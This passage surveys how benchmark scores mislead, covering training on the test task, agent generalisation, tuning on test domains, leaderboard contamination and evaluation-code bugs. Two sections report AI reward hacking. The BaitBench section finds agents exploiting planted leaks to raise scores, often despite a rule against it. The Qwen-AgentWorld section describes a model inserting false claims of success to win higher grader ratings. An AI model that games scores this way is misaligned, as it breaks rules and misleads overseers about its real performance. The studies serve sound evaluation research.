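*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) later compared models with people on pairs of sentences from inference datasets, sometimes with an instruction to do something other than inference. Anyone who follows such an instruction will score badly on inference. When given these instructions, T0++ (the variant of T0 trained on the most data), Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored higher on inference than people did, so they often did the usual task despite the instruction. GPT-4 behaved much like people. Inference was left out of T0++'s training, so the input format alone may have suggested the task, much as a familiar scene did for the robots that ignored their instructions.

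When the instruction was irrelevant but not misleading, people and all the models behaved alike, apparently falling back on a default task. A good score with irrelevant instructions is therefore weak evidence of a flaw in the model. Misleading instructions provide stronger evidence, but the results are for models from 2023 or earlier.

### Training on the test task

If much of a score comes from knowing the format, practising the format will raise it. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training. A developer might add question-and-answer data to pre-training, rewrite web text as questions, or choose the mix of training data by its effect on benchmark scores. These methods don't require any test questions in the training data, so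 a search for copies or semantic duplicates of test items could find nothing. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider such training malpractice.

They tested 56 base models, which are models before any separate instruction training, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The benchmarks were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted

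A = α·max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + noise.

A is accuracy, C is the amount of computation used in pre-training, and r is the accuracy from guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches cₑ, then rises by α for each unit increase in log C. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers began to report practices of this kind, and 0 for older ones. θ, the newer models' average lead at equal computation, was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

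They then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones much less, so the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both benchmarks.

To check the method, they deliberately created a gap between the older models and copies of them by fine-tuning the copies on the task data. When they then fine-tuned both groups, this gap closed too. They also rewrote two other benchmarks, the science questions of ARC-Challenge and the passages of HellaSwag, in MMLU's multiple-choice format.

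| Comparison | Lead before equal fine-tuning | Lead after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, newer over older models | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| GSM8K, newer over older models | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, older models with task practice over those without | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K, older models with task practice over those without | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| ARC-Challenge as multiple choice, newer over older | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag as multiple choice, newer over older | 11.4 | 0.9 |

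ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally use a cloze format, in which the model does not see a list of options and its answer is the option it gives the highest probability as a continuation. In that format, newer and older models differed by about a point or less. On MMLU, switching from multiple choice to cloze cut the newer models' lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. Their advantage on MMLU was therefore mostly skill at multiple choice, because if they had memorised the questions or simply knew more, they should have kept a clear lead on the same questions in cloze format.

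GSM8K had no such check. It is supposed to measure the ability to solve mathematics problems, and the older models may have gained real mathematical skill from the 600,000 problems, skill that the newer models already had. The disappearance of the gap shows that older models can catch up with practice, but it doesn't show that the newer models' skill was superficial.

Equal preparation also changes comparisons between developers. Beforehand, Qwen 1.5 was well ahead of Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families had similar accuracy for the same amount of computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also plotted the best scores of older models and the best scores of all models against computation, and used the area between the two curves to measure progress since November 2023. Equal preparation reduced this area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and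 from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K.

It also affects claims about emergence, the apparently sudden appearance of an ability once models reach a certain size. The older models did no better than chance on MMLU below about 10²² arithmetic operations of pre-training. After practice on 64,000 examples, they began to improve at about a twentieth of that much computation. A logarithmic trend then explained 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%.

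### Unfair advantage or useful skill

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the practice to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organisers of later Games let everyone train this way rather than banning it. On this view, preparation is acceptable and probably impossible to prevent, but unequal preparation among models needs correcting.

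Whether to correct a score for a model's practice at the task depends on what the score is for. A researcher testing whether a new pre-training method uses computation better should correct for it, because otherwise the effect of extra practice looks like the effect of a better method. The corrected score is also more informative for a company that plans to fine-tune a base model on its own data. But someone who will use a finished model to solve mathematics problems benefits from all its practice, so the uncorrected score is the relevant one. There is less reason to count practice at multiple choice, since few users need a model to pick a letter from a list.

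Training every model on the task before testing makes the comparison fairer, but the test then measures how well the models handle new examples of a known task rather than how they would do on an unfamiliar family. This correction also requires access to the models' weights and enough task data. Changing the test format is easier, and for MMLU it was enough to reveal the problem.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

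An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, reads the result and chooses what to do next. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning in an environment such as a simulated shop. The tasks in one environment share the same commands, the same style of feedback and usually the same grader, so new tasks there can be much more familiar to the agent than they look.

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained each agent in one of five text environments and tested it in all five. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items in the game Minecraft (TextCraft), a simulated household (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). The agents started from the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of the model Qwen2.5, which scored 15.3 and 28.6 on WebShop before this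 training.

| Training environment | Gain there (7B) | Average gain in the other four (7B) | WebShop score (7B) | WebShop score (3B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 | 86.5 | 87.9 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | 47.1 | 23.0 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | 38.3 | 14.5 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | 34.3 | 21.9 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | 10.3 | 28.4 |

On average, the 7B agents gained about 41 points in the environment they trained in and 3.4 in other environments. They generalised much better to harder tasks in the same environment. Training only on WebShop's easy tasks raised the 7B agent's score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

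The 7B agent's WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25 after training on BabyAI, which, unlike WebShop, lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list and could no longer choose valid actions without one. An agent they trained on TextCraft also got worse at WebShop after further training on BabyAI, falling from 38.3 to 23.0. But dependence on the list can't be the whole explanation, because the 3B agent had the same list and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, its largest WebShop gain from training on a different environment.

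Training on SearchQA raised the 7B agent's WebShop score by 18.5 points, probably because both involve searching. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained agent pasted its whole instruction into the shop's search box, while the agent trained on SearchQA searched for the key details. This useful skill carried over to a different interface, but the overlap means that WebShop was not an entirely new family for that agent. In all five environments, the agent works through text and writes its reasoning before each action, so some of the smaller gains may come from learning that format.

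### Outside benchmarks with some of the same tools

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, argue that left-out tasks from the training environment are not an adequate test, because an agent can exploit quirks of the tools, graders or task templates that those tasks share with the training tasks. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks using spreadsheets, calendars, browsers and command lines, then tested it on 40 left-out tasks and five benchmarks made by others.

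| Test | Before | After | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 left-out tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 points |
| Toolathlon, long tasks with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, repairs to software | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |
| τ²-Bench, customer service with tools | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4, calls to software functions | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 |

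Mehta and colleagues used no tasks or graders from the outside benchmarks in training, but they acknowledge that they modelled their training tasks on Toolathlon and reused some of its tool servers and tool descriptions. They also chose the base model and the "teacher", Kimi K2.6, partly on the basis of Toolathlon scores. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model to imitate 3,000 of the teacher's successful runs on the training tasks. Of the outside benchmarks, the model improved most on Toolathlon, as one would expect if familiar tools helped.

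SWE-Bench Pro is better evidence of general skill, because the training included no software engineering. The agent also ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts there, up from 38%, although testing was not part of the reward, and it made much shorter changes to the code. Some of these habits may have come from imitating the teacher, which may well have had training in software engineering. Mehta and colleagues did not test the two training stages separately.

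The reward also gave low-scoring attempts up to 0.40 out of 1 for using several tools and finishing normally. An agent would score higher on many benchmarks just by giving up less often. This may explain part of the gain on Toolathlon's office tasks, where the original model solved none and the trained model solved 16.5%. There was only one training run, so it is also unclear how much the gains would vary between runs.

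### A shared grader

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen Team, reports transfer in a different kind of task. The model predicts what an environment will return, such as the text a terminal prints after a command, rather than acting in the environment. In one experiment, the team applied reinforcement learning with terminal data only, then tested the model's predictions in four domains.

| Domain | Before | After | Gain |
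| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal | 32.8 | 47.0 | 14.2 points |
| Search | 20.2 | 32.0 | 11.8 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | 11.5 |
| Tool calls | 53.5 | 58.5 | 5.0 |

The Qwen Team conclude that the model learned general knowledge of how environments respond to actions. But the training reward and the benchmark use the same grading scheme, in which a language model compares the prediction with the real output and rates its format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. This rating made up nine tenths of the training reward, and executable checks made up the rest. The model could therefore have improved on all the tasks by learning what raises the ratings. During training, the team saw it learn to insert remarks that raised its ratings, such as a claim that an operation had succeeded with every field correct, and they took steps to prevent this.

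The pattern of gains also makes it unclear whether the model learned a general skill. Practice with terminals should help with software engineering, which uses many of the same commands, but it can teach the model little about what a search engine will find. Yet Search scores rose just as much, and the gains appeared within the first ten training steps. The model may have quickly learned to use the earlier conversation better, which would be a general skill, or to write in the style that the grading scheme rewards. In a separate run on all seven of the team's domains, factuality improved most in relative terms. This is evidence against a purely stylistic explanation, but that run included search data.

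### Changing one part of an environment

These studies change many things between training and test, so a gain or loss has several possible causes. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, propose a more exact description of what is new. They define an environment as

E = (S, A, T, O, Ω, Y),

where S is the set of possible states, A the available actions, T the rules by which actions change the state, O the possible observations, Ω the way a state produces an observation, and Y the feedback. A new task changes only the goal, the constraints, the starting point or the test of success. A new environment changes how actions lead to observations and feedback. Two programs with different code count as the same environment if no agent could tell them apart by acting in them. Zhang and colleagues recommend varying one component while keeping the others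 fixed.

Xi and colleagues could train one agent on BabyAI with the list of actions and another without it, then test both on WebShop. If only the agent with the list got worse, their explanation would be right for that model. Mehta and colleagues could compare Toolathlon tasks that use the reused servers with tasks that use only unfamiliar ones, or rename the tools and rewrite their descriptions. The Qwen Team could score the untrained domains with executable checks alone. If the gains remained after these changes, familiar tools or a familiar grader could not explain them.

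Equal preparation, which corrects for training on the test task, also works for agents, and one experiment by Xi and colleagues comes close to it. Training on WebShop raised the 7B agent's TextCraft score from 33.6 to 40.8 without any practice on TextCraft. After full training on TextCraft, the agent that had first trained on WebShop scored 82.5, compared with 80.9 for an agent that had not. The lead shrank from about seven points to 1.6, so the WebShop training had mainly given the agent a head start.

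## Benchmarks used repeatedly to choose methods

Research groups often compare methods on the same benchmark for years, and each group tries many settings before it publishes a score. The calculations for the best of k methods show how much this could inflate the winner's score. In practice, the effect also depends on which data groups use to choose settings and whether they tune the competing methods equally well.

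### Domain generalisation under equal tuning

In domain generalisation, a model learns one task from several sources or styles of data, called domains, and researchers test it on a domain it was not trained on. For example, the PACS dataset shows the same seven kinds of object in paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. A model trains on three styles and must classify the objects in the fourth. Between 2017 and 2019, the best published average accuracy on PACS rose from 69.2% to 84.5%, and each new record came with a new specialised method.

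*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) checked whether the methods deserved the credit. It introduced DomainBed, a testing program with seven datasets, and compared eight specialised methods with plain training, which minimises the error over the images from all the training domains together. Every method was tried with 20 randomly drawn settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times with new random choices, so that the error margins would include luck in the search for settings. This required training 45,900 networks.

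Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing one of the 20 settings. The first is to pick the setting with the highest accuracy on images set aside from the training domains, which assumes that the test domain will resemble them. The second is to leave out each training domain in turn and pick the setting that does best on the domains left out. The third is to use images from the test domain. They do not accept this third rule as a valid way to benchmark, but included it, with a limit of 20 evaluations per method, for methods that come without a selection rule. Some earlier researchers had not explained how they chose their settings, so they may have used the test domain too.

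| Data used to choose the settings | Plain training | Best specialised method | Worst specialised method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set-aside images from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 65.5% |
| Training domains left out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% | 61.1% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% | 68.2% |

No specialised method beat plain training by a full point under any rule for choosing settings. Choosing settings on the test domain raised plain training's average by 1.9 points. If a team tuned its new method on the test domain but tuned the baseline only on the training domains, it could report a lead of about two points for a method that was no better.

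Plain training also beat the best published results, scoring 85.7% on PACS compared with 84.5%. This comparison is less fair, because most earlier work on PACS used a smaller network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that some older methods might overtake plain training if they had the same network, image augmentation and tuning.

The rule for choosing settings matters most on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a deliberate shortcut cue. In two of its domains a digit's colour usually agrees with its label, and in the third it usually contradicts it. One of the specialised methods, invariant risk minimisation, looks for features that predict the label equally well in every training domain, so it should learn to ignore colour. When the third domain was the test and the settings were chosen using data from the training domains, this method and plain training both scored 10%, as a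 model that relied entirely on colour would. When the settings were chosen using data from the test domain, invariant risk minimisation scored 65% and plain training 30%. The method can learn to ignore colour, but choosing the settings that make it do so requires data from the test domain.

Colored MNIST also determined which method ranked first. Under the second and third rules, that method was MMD, which makes the network's features follow similar distributions in every domain. On the other six datasets, plain training scored 0.3 points higher than MMD under both rules.

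Another of the datasets, Rotated MNIST, usually contains the same 1,000 digit images at each of six angles, so a model can be tested on digits it was trained on at other angles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz considered this a leak of test data and used different digits for each angle.

Overlap with earlier training remained, because the networks were pretrained on ImageNet photographs for every dataset except the two digit ones. On PACS, plain training scored 97.8% when photographs were the test domain, but only 78.0% on cartoons and 79.1% on sketches. Photographs were the only style in PACS that the network had already trained on, but they may also be easier to classify, so the gap does not measure how much the overlap inflated the score. A system that starts from OpenCLIP or a similar model trained on web images has almost certainly trained on cartoons and sketches too, so leaving a style out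 of the last stage of training does little to test how the system would handle a style that was new to it.

### Embedding models that train on the benchmark's own datasets

Every method in DomainBed trained on the same data, but organisers of public leaderboards can rarely arrange this. One such leaderboard, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), ranks embedding models, which search engines and other programs use to compare texts. *MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the benchmark with 58 datasets for eight kinds of task.

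Many of these datasets have a public training split, and a developer can train on it without using the test items. The model's score is then a fair estimate of its performance on new examples of the tasks it was trained on. But a company that uses the ranking to choose a model usually wants to know how well the model will do on the company's own documents.

Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, describe the maintainers' answer, a label called the zero-shot score:

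z = 1 − n_train / n_total,

where n_total is the number of datasets in the benchmark and n_train is the number that the model trained on. A model that trained on 10 of 40 datasets gets 75%. The model e5-mistral-7b-instruct gets 95% on the newer English version and still performs well across the benchmark. On the older English version, Chung and colleagues plotted models' average results against their zero-shot scores and concluded that the highest-ranking models owed their results to training on benchmark tasks. That is plausible, but the plot compares models that also differ in other ways, so it cannot show how many points the training added.

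The label also counts only the datasets that developers declare, and it does not count training material written to resemble a benchmark dataset. A model with a score of 100% may therefore have trained extensively on benchmark datasets or on material like them.

At first the MTEB leaderboard showed only models with a zero-shot score of 100% and models with unknown training data. This hid any model whose developer admitted to training on even one benchmark dataset, but not models whose developers disclosed nothing. After users complained that this punished honesty, the maintainers replaced the filter with more detailed information. According to the Futurum Group's *Does the New MTEB Leaderboard Set a New Standard*, the new leaderboard marks results as zero-shot or trained.

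The maintainers have also turned to hidden data. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) presents a benchmark for document search that combines public datasets with 13 private ones, which only the maintainers can use for testing. They promise not to publish models trained on the private data. In *Evaluating static models on RTEB*, the blogger stephantul points out that keeping datasets private stops developers with a lot of computing power from climbing the ranking by trial and error on their own, though testing every model is a lot of work for the maintainers.

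Some models score notably lower on the private datasets, which Hugging Face interprets as a sign of overfitting. Language could explain part of the drop. Seven of the 13 private datasets are in German, French or Japanese, while only four of the 20 listed public ones involve a language other than English. A reader of the announcement noticed that English-only models tended to do worse on the private part. A model may also have trained on the private datasets' texts without anyone having seen the test, because several of the datasets come from public sources, including the question-answering collection TAT-QA and code on GitHub.

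Researchers can also skip the private datasets. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026), a paper on combining embedding models, reports results only for RTEB's 16 open datasets, so the private ones offer no protection for those results.

Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, kept the public datasets but had a language model rewrite the texts during testing, for example by paraphrasing, summarising or translating them. The average score of 11 models on English datasets fell by 8.4 points, or 4.6 points without the translations. NV-Embed-v2 dropped from first place to fourth. Some of the loss comes from the rewriting itself. People rated the similarity of sentence pairs from 0 to 5, before and after the pairs were paraphrased, and 12% of the ratings moved by more than a point.

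Rewriting a text can show whether a model depends on its exact wording. But a model that gained skill from a dataset's training part would still have that skill on the rewritten text, so the test does not establish whether the original scores overstate performance on other tasks.

### AI agents that pursue a public score

AI agents can now search for better methods by editing a program and keeping the changes that raise its score. Prasad and colleagues designed BaitBench to measure how often agents accept a gain from a shortcut that will not carry over to new data. Each agent receives a training set, a public test set and a program that scores its predictions. When its time runs out, the researchers score its solution on a hidden test set without the shortcut.

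Two of the tasks contain the shared sources and near-duplicates described earlier. In the third, every label is chosen at random with equal odds, so no legitimate method can do better than 50% on new data, and a good researcher would report that there is nothing to learn. The datasets have 100, 10,000 or 100,000 rows. In half of the runs, the instructions forbid relying on leaks, duplicates or overlap.

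| Agent | Runs judged to exploit a flaw, no rule | With the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |

The rule worked well only for GPT-5.4. Among the other six agents, the average reduction was about three points. Kimi K2.5 looks restrained partly because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it logged experiments, its rate was 47%.

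The rate was about 56% whether or not the agents were asked to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it. In preliminary tests on another benchmark, an instruction to log experiments had seemed to stop the cheating, but there were only three runs with the instruction and three without.

The share of runs that the judges classed as exploiting a flaw fell from 71% with 100 rows to 48% with 100,000 rows. Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data makes an honest solution easier to find. On the coin-flip task, more data also reduces the effect of luck. With 100 rows, the public test has only 20 items, so the standard error of a score is 11 points and the best of a few attempts can look impressive by chance. With 100,000 rows, the standard error is a third of a point. The decline did not appear in the task with shared sources, where looking up a source's earlier values remains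 the easiest way to get a low error at any dataset size.

The rates also varied by task, from 82.5% with shared sources and 72.5% with near-duplicates to 16.3% with coin flips. The coin-flip figure depends on a fairly lenient definition. Agents often read the forbidden test labels while comparing models, but the judges did not count this if the final solution made no use of it.

The runs without the added rule are better evidence of score-seeking than of disobedience, because the basic instructions asked for the best possible score and averaging earlier values from the same source broke none of the listed rules. In the runs with the rule, agents could not be said to be following instructions, yet the exploit rate was still 54%. Another language-model judge reviewed the runs that both original judges had classed as exploits. It found that six of the seven agents had shown awareness of the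 shortcut in at least 88% of their reviewed runs, so ignorance is not a good explanation. Because Prasad and colleagues planted the flaws, their results do not show how often agents would find such flaws in ordinary benchmarks.

### Rankings that survived fresh test data

The image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have been heavily reused, so they should be among the worst affected if heavy reuse always ruins a test set. More than 15,000 papers include results on CIFAR-10, which contains tiny pictures in ten classes. To check for damage, researchers built new test sets for both benchmarks by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set.

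The pattern of losses suggests that reusing the test did not cause them. If newer models had improved by fitting quirks of the old test pictures, their lead over older models should have shrunk on the new ones. Instead, their lead grew, because each point gained on the original test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. The researchers concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder.

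Researchers also found little overfitting in a much larger study of 120 Kaggle competitions, which covered many kinds of data and model. During a competition, participants see their scores on one part of the test data, but the final ranking uses their scores on another part.

In the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), Moritz Hardt asks why benchmarks have worked as well as they have. In an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that their main scientific product is the ranking of models rather than the scores. The ranking of popular models on CIFAR-10 largely agrees with their ranking on ImageNet. The ranking even held when researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web pictures designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. Accuracies do not carry over, even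 between similar datasets.

The original ImageNet ranking of methods was a good guide to their ranking on the rebuilt test, but the original scores were more than ten points too high. Such a benchmark can help a reader choose the better of two methods, but it is less helpful to a reader who sees a score of 90% and expects 90% on new data.

### Conditions that differ in multi-task benchmarks

The rebuilt test sets and the Kaggle competitions tested models on new examples of tasks they were trained on. They show that repeatedly using a test set to choose methods did little harm to the weakest claim a score can support, which is that a model will do well on new examples of the same tasks. They are not direct evidence about how models perform on new task families.

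In the ImageNet era, developers mostly trained on the same images, so a higher score usually meant a better method. Hardt points out that nobody outside a company can now control what a language model trained on, and that a weaker model may rank higher because it was better prepared for the benchmark. Hardt proposes the equal preparation described earlier, which for MTEB would mean training every model on the same parts of the benchmark.

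When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding other models can change the order of two models already in it, a problem that a single test set does not have. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare such a benchmark to an election in which the models are candidates and the tasks are voters. Suppose that model A beats model B on two of three tasks, and that the benchmark ranks models by their average place. A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two weaker models are added that come last on the first two tasks but fall between B and A on the third, A's places become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2. B's places do not change, so B now leads even though neither model's score has changed on any task.

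Averaging scores instead of ranks prevents this reversal, but it gives the most weight to the tasks on which scores vary most. With settings chosen on the test domain, the nine DomainBed methods scored within half a point of each other on Rotated MNIST but almost 13 points apart on Colored MNIST, which is how that one artificial dataset could decide the winner. More diverse tasks make a benchmark more representative of new problems, but according to Zhang and Hardt, they also make its ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes, so the order of the leading models is less reliable.

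Rankings of embedding models seem less stable than those of image classifiers. On a 2026 benchmark of Portuguese texts, the ranks of 55 models correlated at 0.75 with their ranks on the global multilingual leaderboard. The global ranking was a useful guide overall, but its third-placed model came 49th on the Portuguese texts.

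## Case reports of faulty evaluation code and settings

Benchmark scores are a sound basis for choosing between methods only if the evaluation code works as its users think it does. Evidence that it doesn't usually comes from a bug report or a follow-up paper about one piece of software. Such a case report can establish that a fault occurred, how it changed the scores and why it escaped notice, but not how common such faults are. Researchers probably search harder for the cause of a disappointing score than of a good one, and a fault that adds a single point may never look suspicious. Outsiders also need access to the code or data to find problems. They could find the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's training data because the data was public, and few-shot learning has well-documented cases partly because so much of its code is public.

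### A tutorial that left out a shuffle setting

Google's *Announcing Meta-Dataset*, published in May 2020, pointed researchers to the code for Meta-Dataset, the benchmark of ten image collections, and to a notebook that demonstrated how to use it. The notebook's examples left out the shuffle_buffer_size setting, without which the program reads each class's images in the order they are stored in the file.

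Image order mattered most for Traffic Signs, one of the two datasets used only for testing. Its images are video frames, and each run of 30 frames shows one physical sign. If a task needs five support images and ten query images of a class, the program takes the next 15 frames, most or all of which show the same sign from nearly the same position. The network can classify the query images by matching them to almost identical support images, without learning what distinguishes one type of sign from another.

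Meta-Dataset's maintainers described the fault in a GitHub bug report, *No shuffling of examples in introduction notebook*, known as issue 54. They also noticed an effect in the opposite direction. During training on small datasets, the first images of a class kept landing in the support set and the later ones in the query set, so the model was trained on less varied tasks. Meta-Dataset's own training program did not have the fault, because it takes the setting from a configuration file, but code that other researchers had modelled on the notebook did.

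*Learning a Universal Template for Few-shot Dataset Generalization* (2021) reports Traffic Signs scores before and after the correction, both for its own method, FLUTE, and for earlier methods.

| Method | Images in file order | Shuffled images | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUTE | 74.8% | 58.4% | 16.4 points |
| Simple CNAPs | 73.5% | 59.2% | 14.3 |
| SUR | 70.4% | 53.4% | 17.0 |
| URT | 69.4% | 51.1% | 18.3 |
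| CNAPs | 60.2% | 56.5% | 3.7 |

The FLUTE figures give the most direct comparison because they come from one trained model tested both ways. CNAPs rose from last place in this table to third, but its developers seem to have retrained it in the meantime, since its scores on the other collections changed too. Readers could not have detected the problem from the usual confidence interval, which was only ±0.7 points for FLUTE's inflated score.

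Averaging across collections also made the error look much smaller. FLUTE's average over all 13 test collections (Meta-Dataset's ten and three later additions) fell by only 1.2 points after the correction.

Vasconcelos, Larochelle and colleagues (2020), in *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks*, found the same fault in SUR's public code. They corrected it, retrained SUR and got 51.8% on Traffic Signs, almost 19 points below the earlier score. On the other 12 collections, their scores were less than five points from the earlier ones, with six higher and six lower. This fits the explanation that the order of the video frames caused the large drop.

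The maintainers updated the notebook and changed the data preparation program to shuffle the traffic signs once. That did not help researchers who had already prepared their copy of the data, or whose own code still read small training sets in a fixed order. The CNAPs developers corrected their code in December 2020. Triantafillou and colleagues now keep a leaderboard with shuffled Traffic Signs results, and ask anyone whose code had the fault to test again and preferably retrain. A later method, TSA, scores 83.6% on that leaderboard. Comparing this with FLUTE's uncorrected score would show an improvement of nine points instead of 25.

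A separate program for reading Meta-Dataset had the same fault. According to the GitHub discussion *shuffle buffer issue*, a user noticed that the program's scores mostly matched the official ones but were too good on Traffic Signs and a couple of other collections. The program's author first had it shuffle ten images at a time, which can't break up a run of 30. Shuffling the recommended 1,000 images at a time took so much memory that the user's cluster stopped the jobs. The author then made an index of where each image begins and ends in the file, so the program could read the images in any order.

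After this repair, the two programs still disagreed on ImageNet, and the author traced at least part of the difference to how they shrink images. One model scored 52.7% with the official program, and 59.7% when that program smoothed the images as the new one did. This seven-point difference is larger than the gap between many published methods, though it is not caused by a leak.

Shuffling reduces the leak in Traffic Signs but does not remove it. The collection has about 39,000 images in 43 classes, and an average class has about 900 images of 30 physical signs. With five randomly chosen support images per class, a query image has about a 15% chance of showing the same sign as one of them. With 20, the chance is nearly half. The corrected scores may therefore still somewhat overestimate performance on signs that the model has never seen.

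### Test images that help to classify each other

Batch normalisation is a standard step in deep networks that rescales the numbers inside the network:

a′ = γ(a − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

Here a is a number the network computes from an image, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of such numbers over a batch of images, γ and β are learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In ordinary image classification, the network keeps running averages of μ and σ² during training and uses them at test time. The original MAML code, from 2017, instead computes μ and σ² from the query images of each test task. The prediction for one query image therefore depends on the other query images, though not on their labels. Such methods are called transductive.

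Suppose a layer reduces each picture to one number. The network then subtracts the query set's mean and classifies anything above zero as a dog and anything below zero as a cat. The query set has two cats, with values 2 and 3, and two dogs, with values 7 and 8. The mean is 5, so the network classifies all four correctly. If the photographs in a new task are darker and every value is 4 lower, the mean falls to 1 and the classifications are still correct, whereas a network with a fixed mean of 5 would classify all four animals as cats.

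This works because the query set has as many cats as dogs, which puts the mean between the two classes. If it instead contains four dogs, with values 7, 7, 8 and 8, the mean is 7.5 and the network calls two of them cats. The network classified the dog with value 7 correctly in the first batch but gets it wrong here, though only the other pictures have changed. If the query set has only one picture, subtracting the mean always leaves zero.

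Bronskill, Gordon and colleagues (*TaskNorm*, 2020) tested MAML on whole query sets, one image at a time and one class at a time. They also trained MAML with their own method, TaskNorm, which takes the mean and variance partly from the support set and partly from the single image being classified.

| Test | Whole query set | One image at a time | One class at a time | With TaskNorm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
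| Omniglot, 5 classes, 1 example | 98.4% | 21.6% | 21.6% | 94.4% |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 5 examples | 96.6% | 5.5% | 14.5% | 96.3% |
| miniImageNet, 5 classes, 1 example | 45.5% | 26.9% | 26.9% | 42.4% |
| miniImageNet, 5 classes, 5 examples | 59.7% | 30.3% | 27.2% | 58.7% |

The fall from 59.7% to 30.3% shows how much the trained model relied on seeing a balanced set of query images. It overstates the advantage of using the whole query set in a comparison of methods, because a team that could not do so would have trained its network differently. In these tests, the advantage was between 0.3 and four points over TaskNorm, and larger over the alternatives that existed at the time. Instance normalisation, which uses only the image itself, reached 54.3% in the last test, and running averages did no better than guessing. A new method that used instance normalisation could therefore have looked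 several points worse than MAML for a reason unrelated to how well it learned.

Bronskill and colleagues' MAML figures may all be slightly too high. The test program measures accuracy after each of ten adaptation steps, and they reported the highest of the ten. They did this for every kind of normalisation, so it probably made little difference to the comparison.

Bronskill and colleagues object that papers using MAML's normalisation rarely said it was transductive, although others had pointed out in 2018 that it confounded comparisons. They do not reject transductive methods in general, and they mention algorithms designed to use the whole query set. They argue that researchers must label such methods, since a transductive method has more information than a non-transductive one. It may also fail if images arrive one by one, and it can breach privacy if the images belong to different people.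 Someone sorting a whole folder of photographs at once could legitimately use such a method, but the folder would rarely have equal numbers of each class.

Transductive normalisation, which uses the whole query set, is not always an advantage. On Meta-Dataset, where the class balance varies and support sets can be large, CNAPs had an average rank of 2.4 with TaskNorm and 3.9 with transductive normalisation (lower is better). These ranks cover 13 datasets, including Traffic Signs. *Learning a Universal Template for Few-shot Dataset Generalization* left TaskNorm's Traffic Signs score out of its corrected comparison because of the shuffle fault.

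The Meta-Dataset leaderboard now lists Transductive CNAPS separately from Simple CNAPS, so the name tells readers that the method uses the query images together.

### Confidence intervals from reused images

Few-shot papers usually test a model on several hundred tasks, and Triantafillou and colleagues recommended 600 for Meta-Dataset. The 95% confidence interval is then

average accuracy ± 1.96 s/√T,

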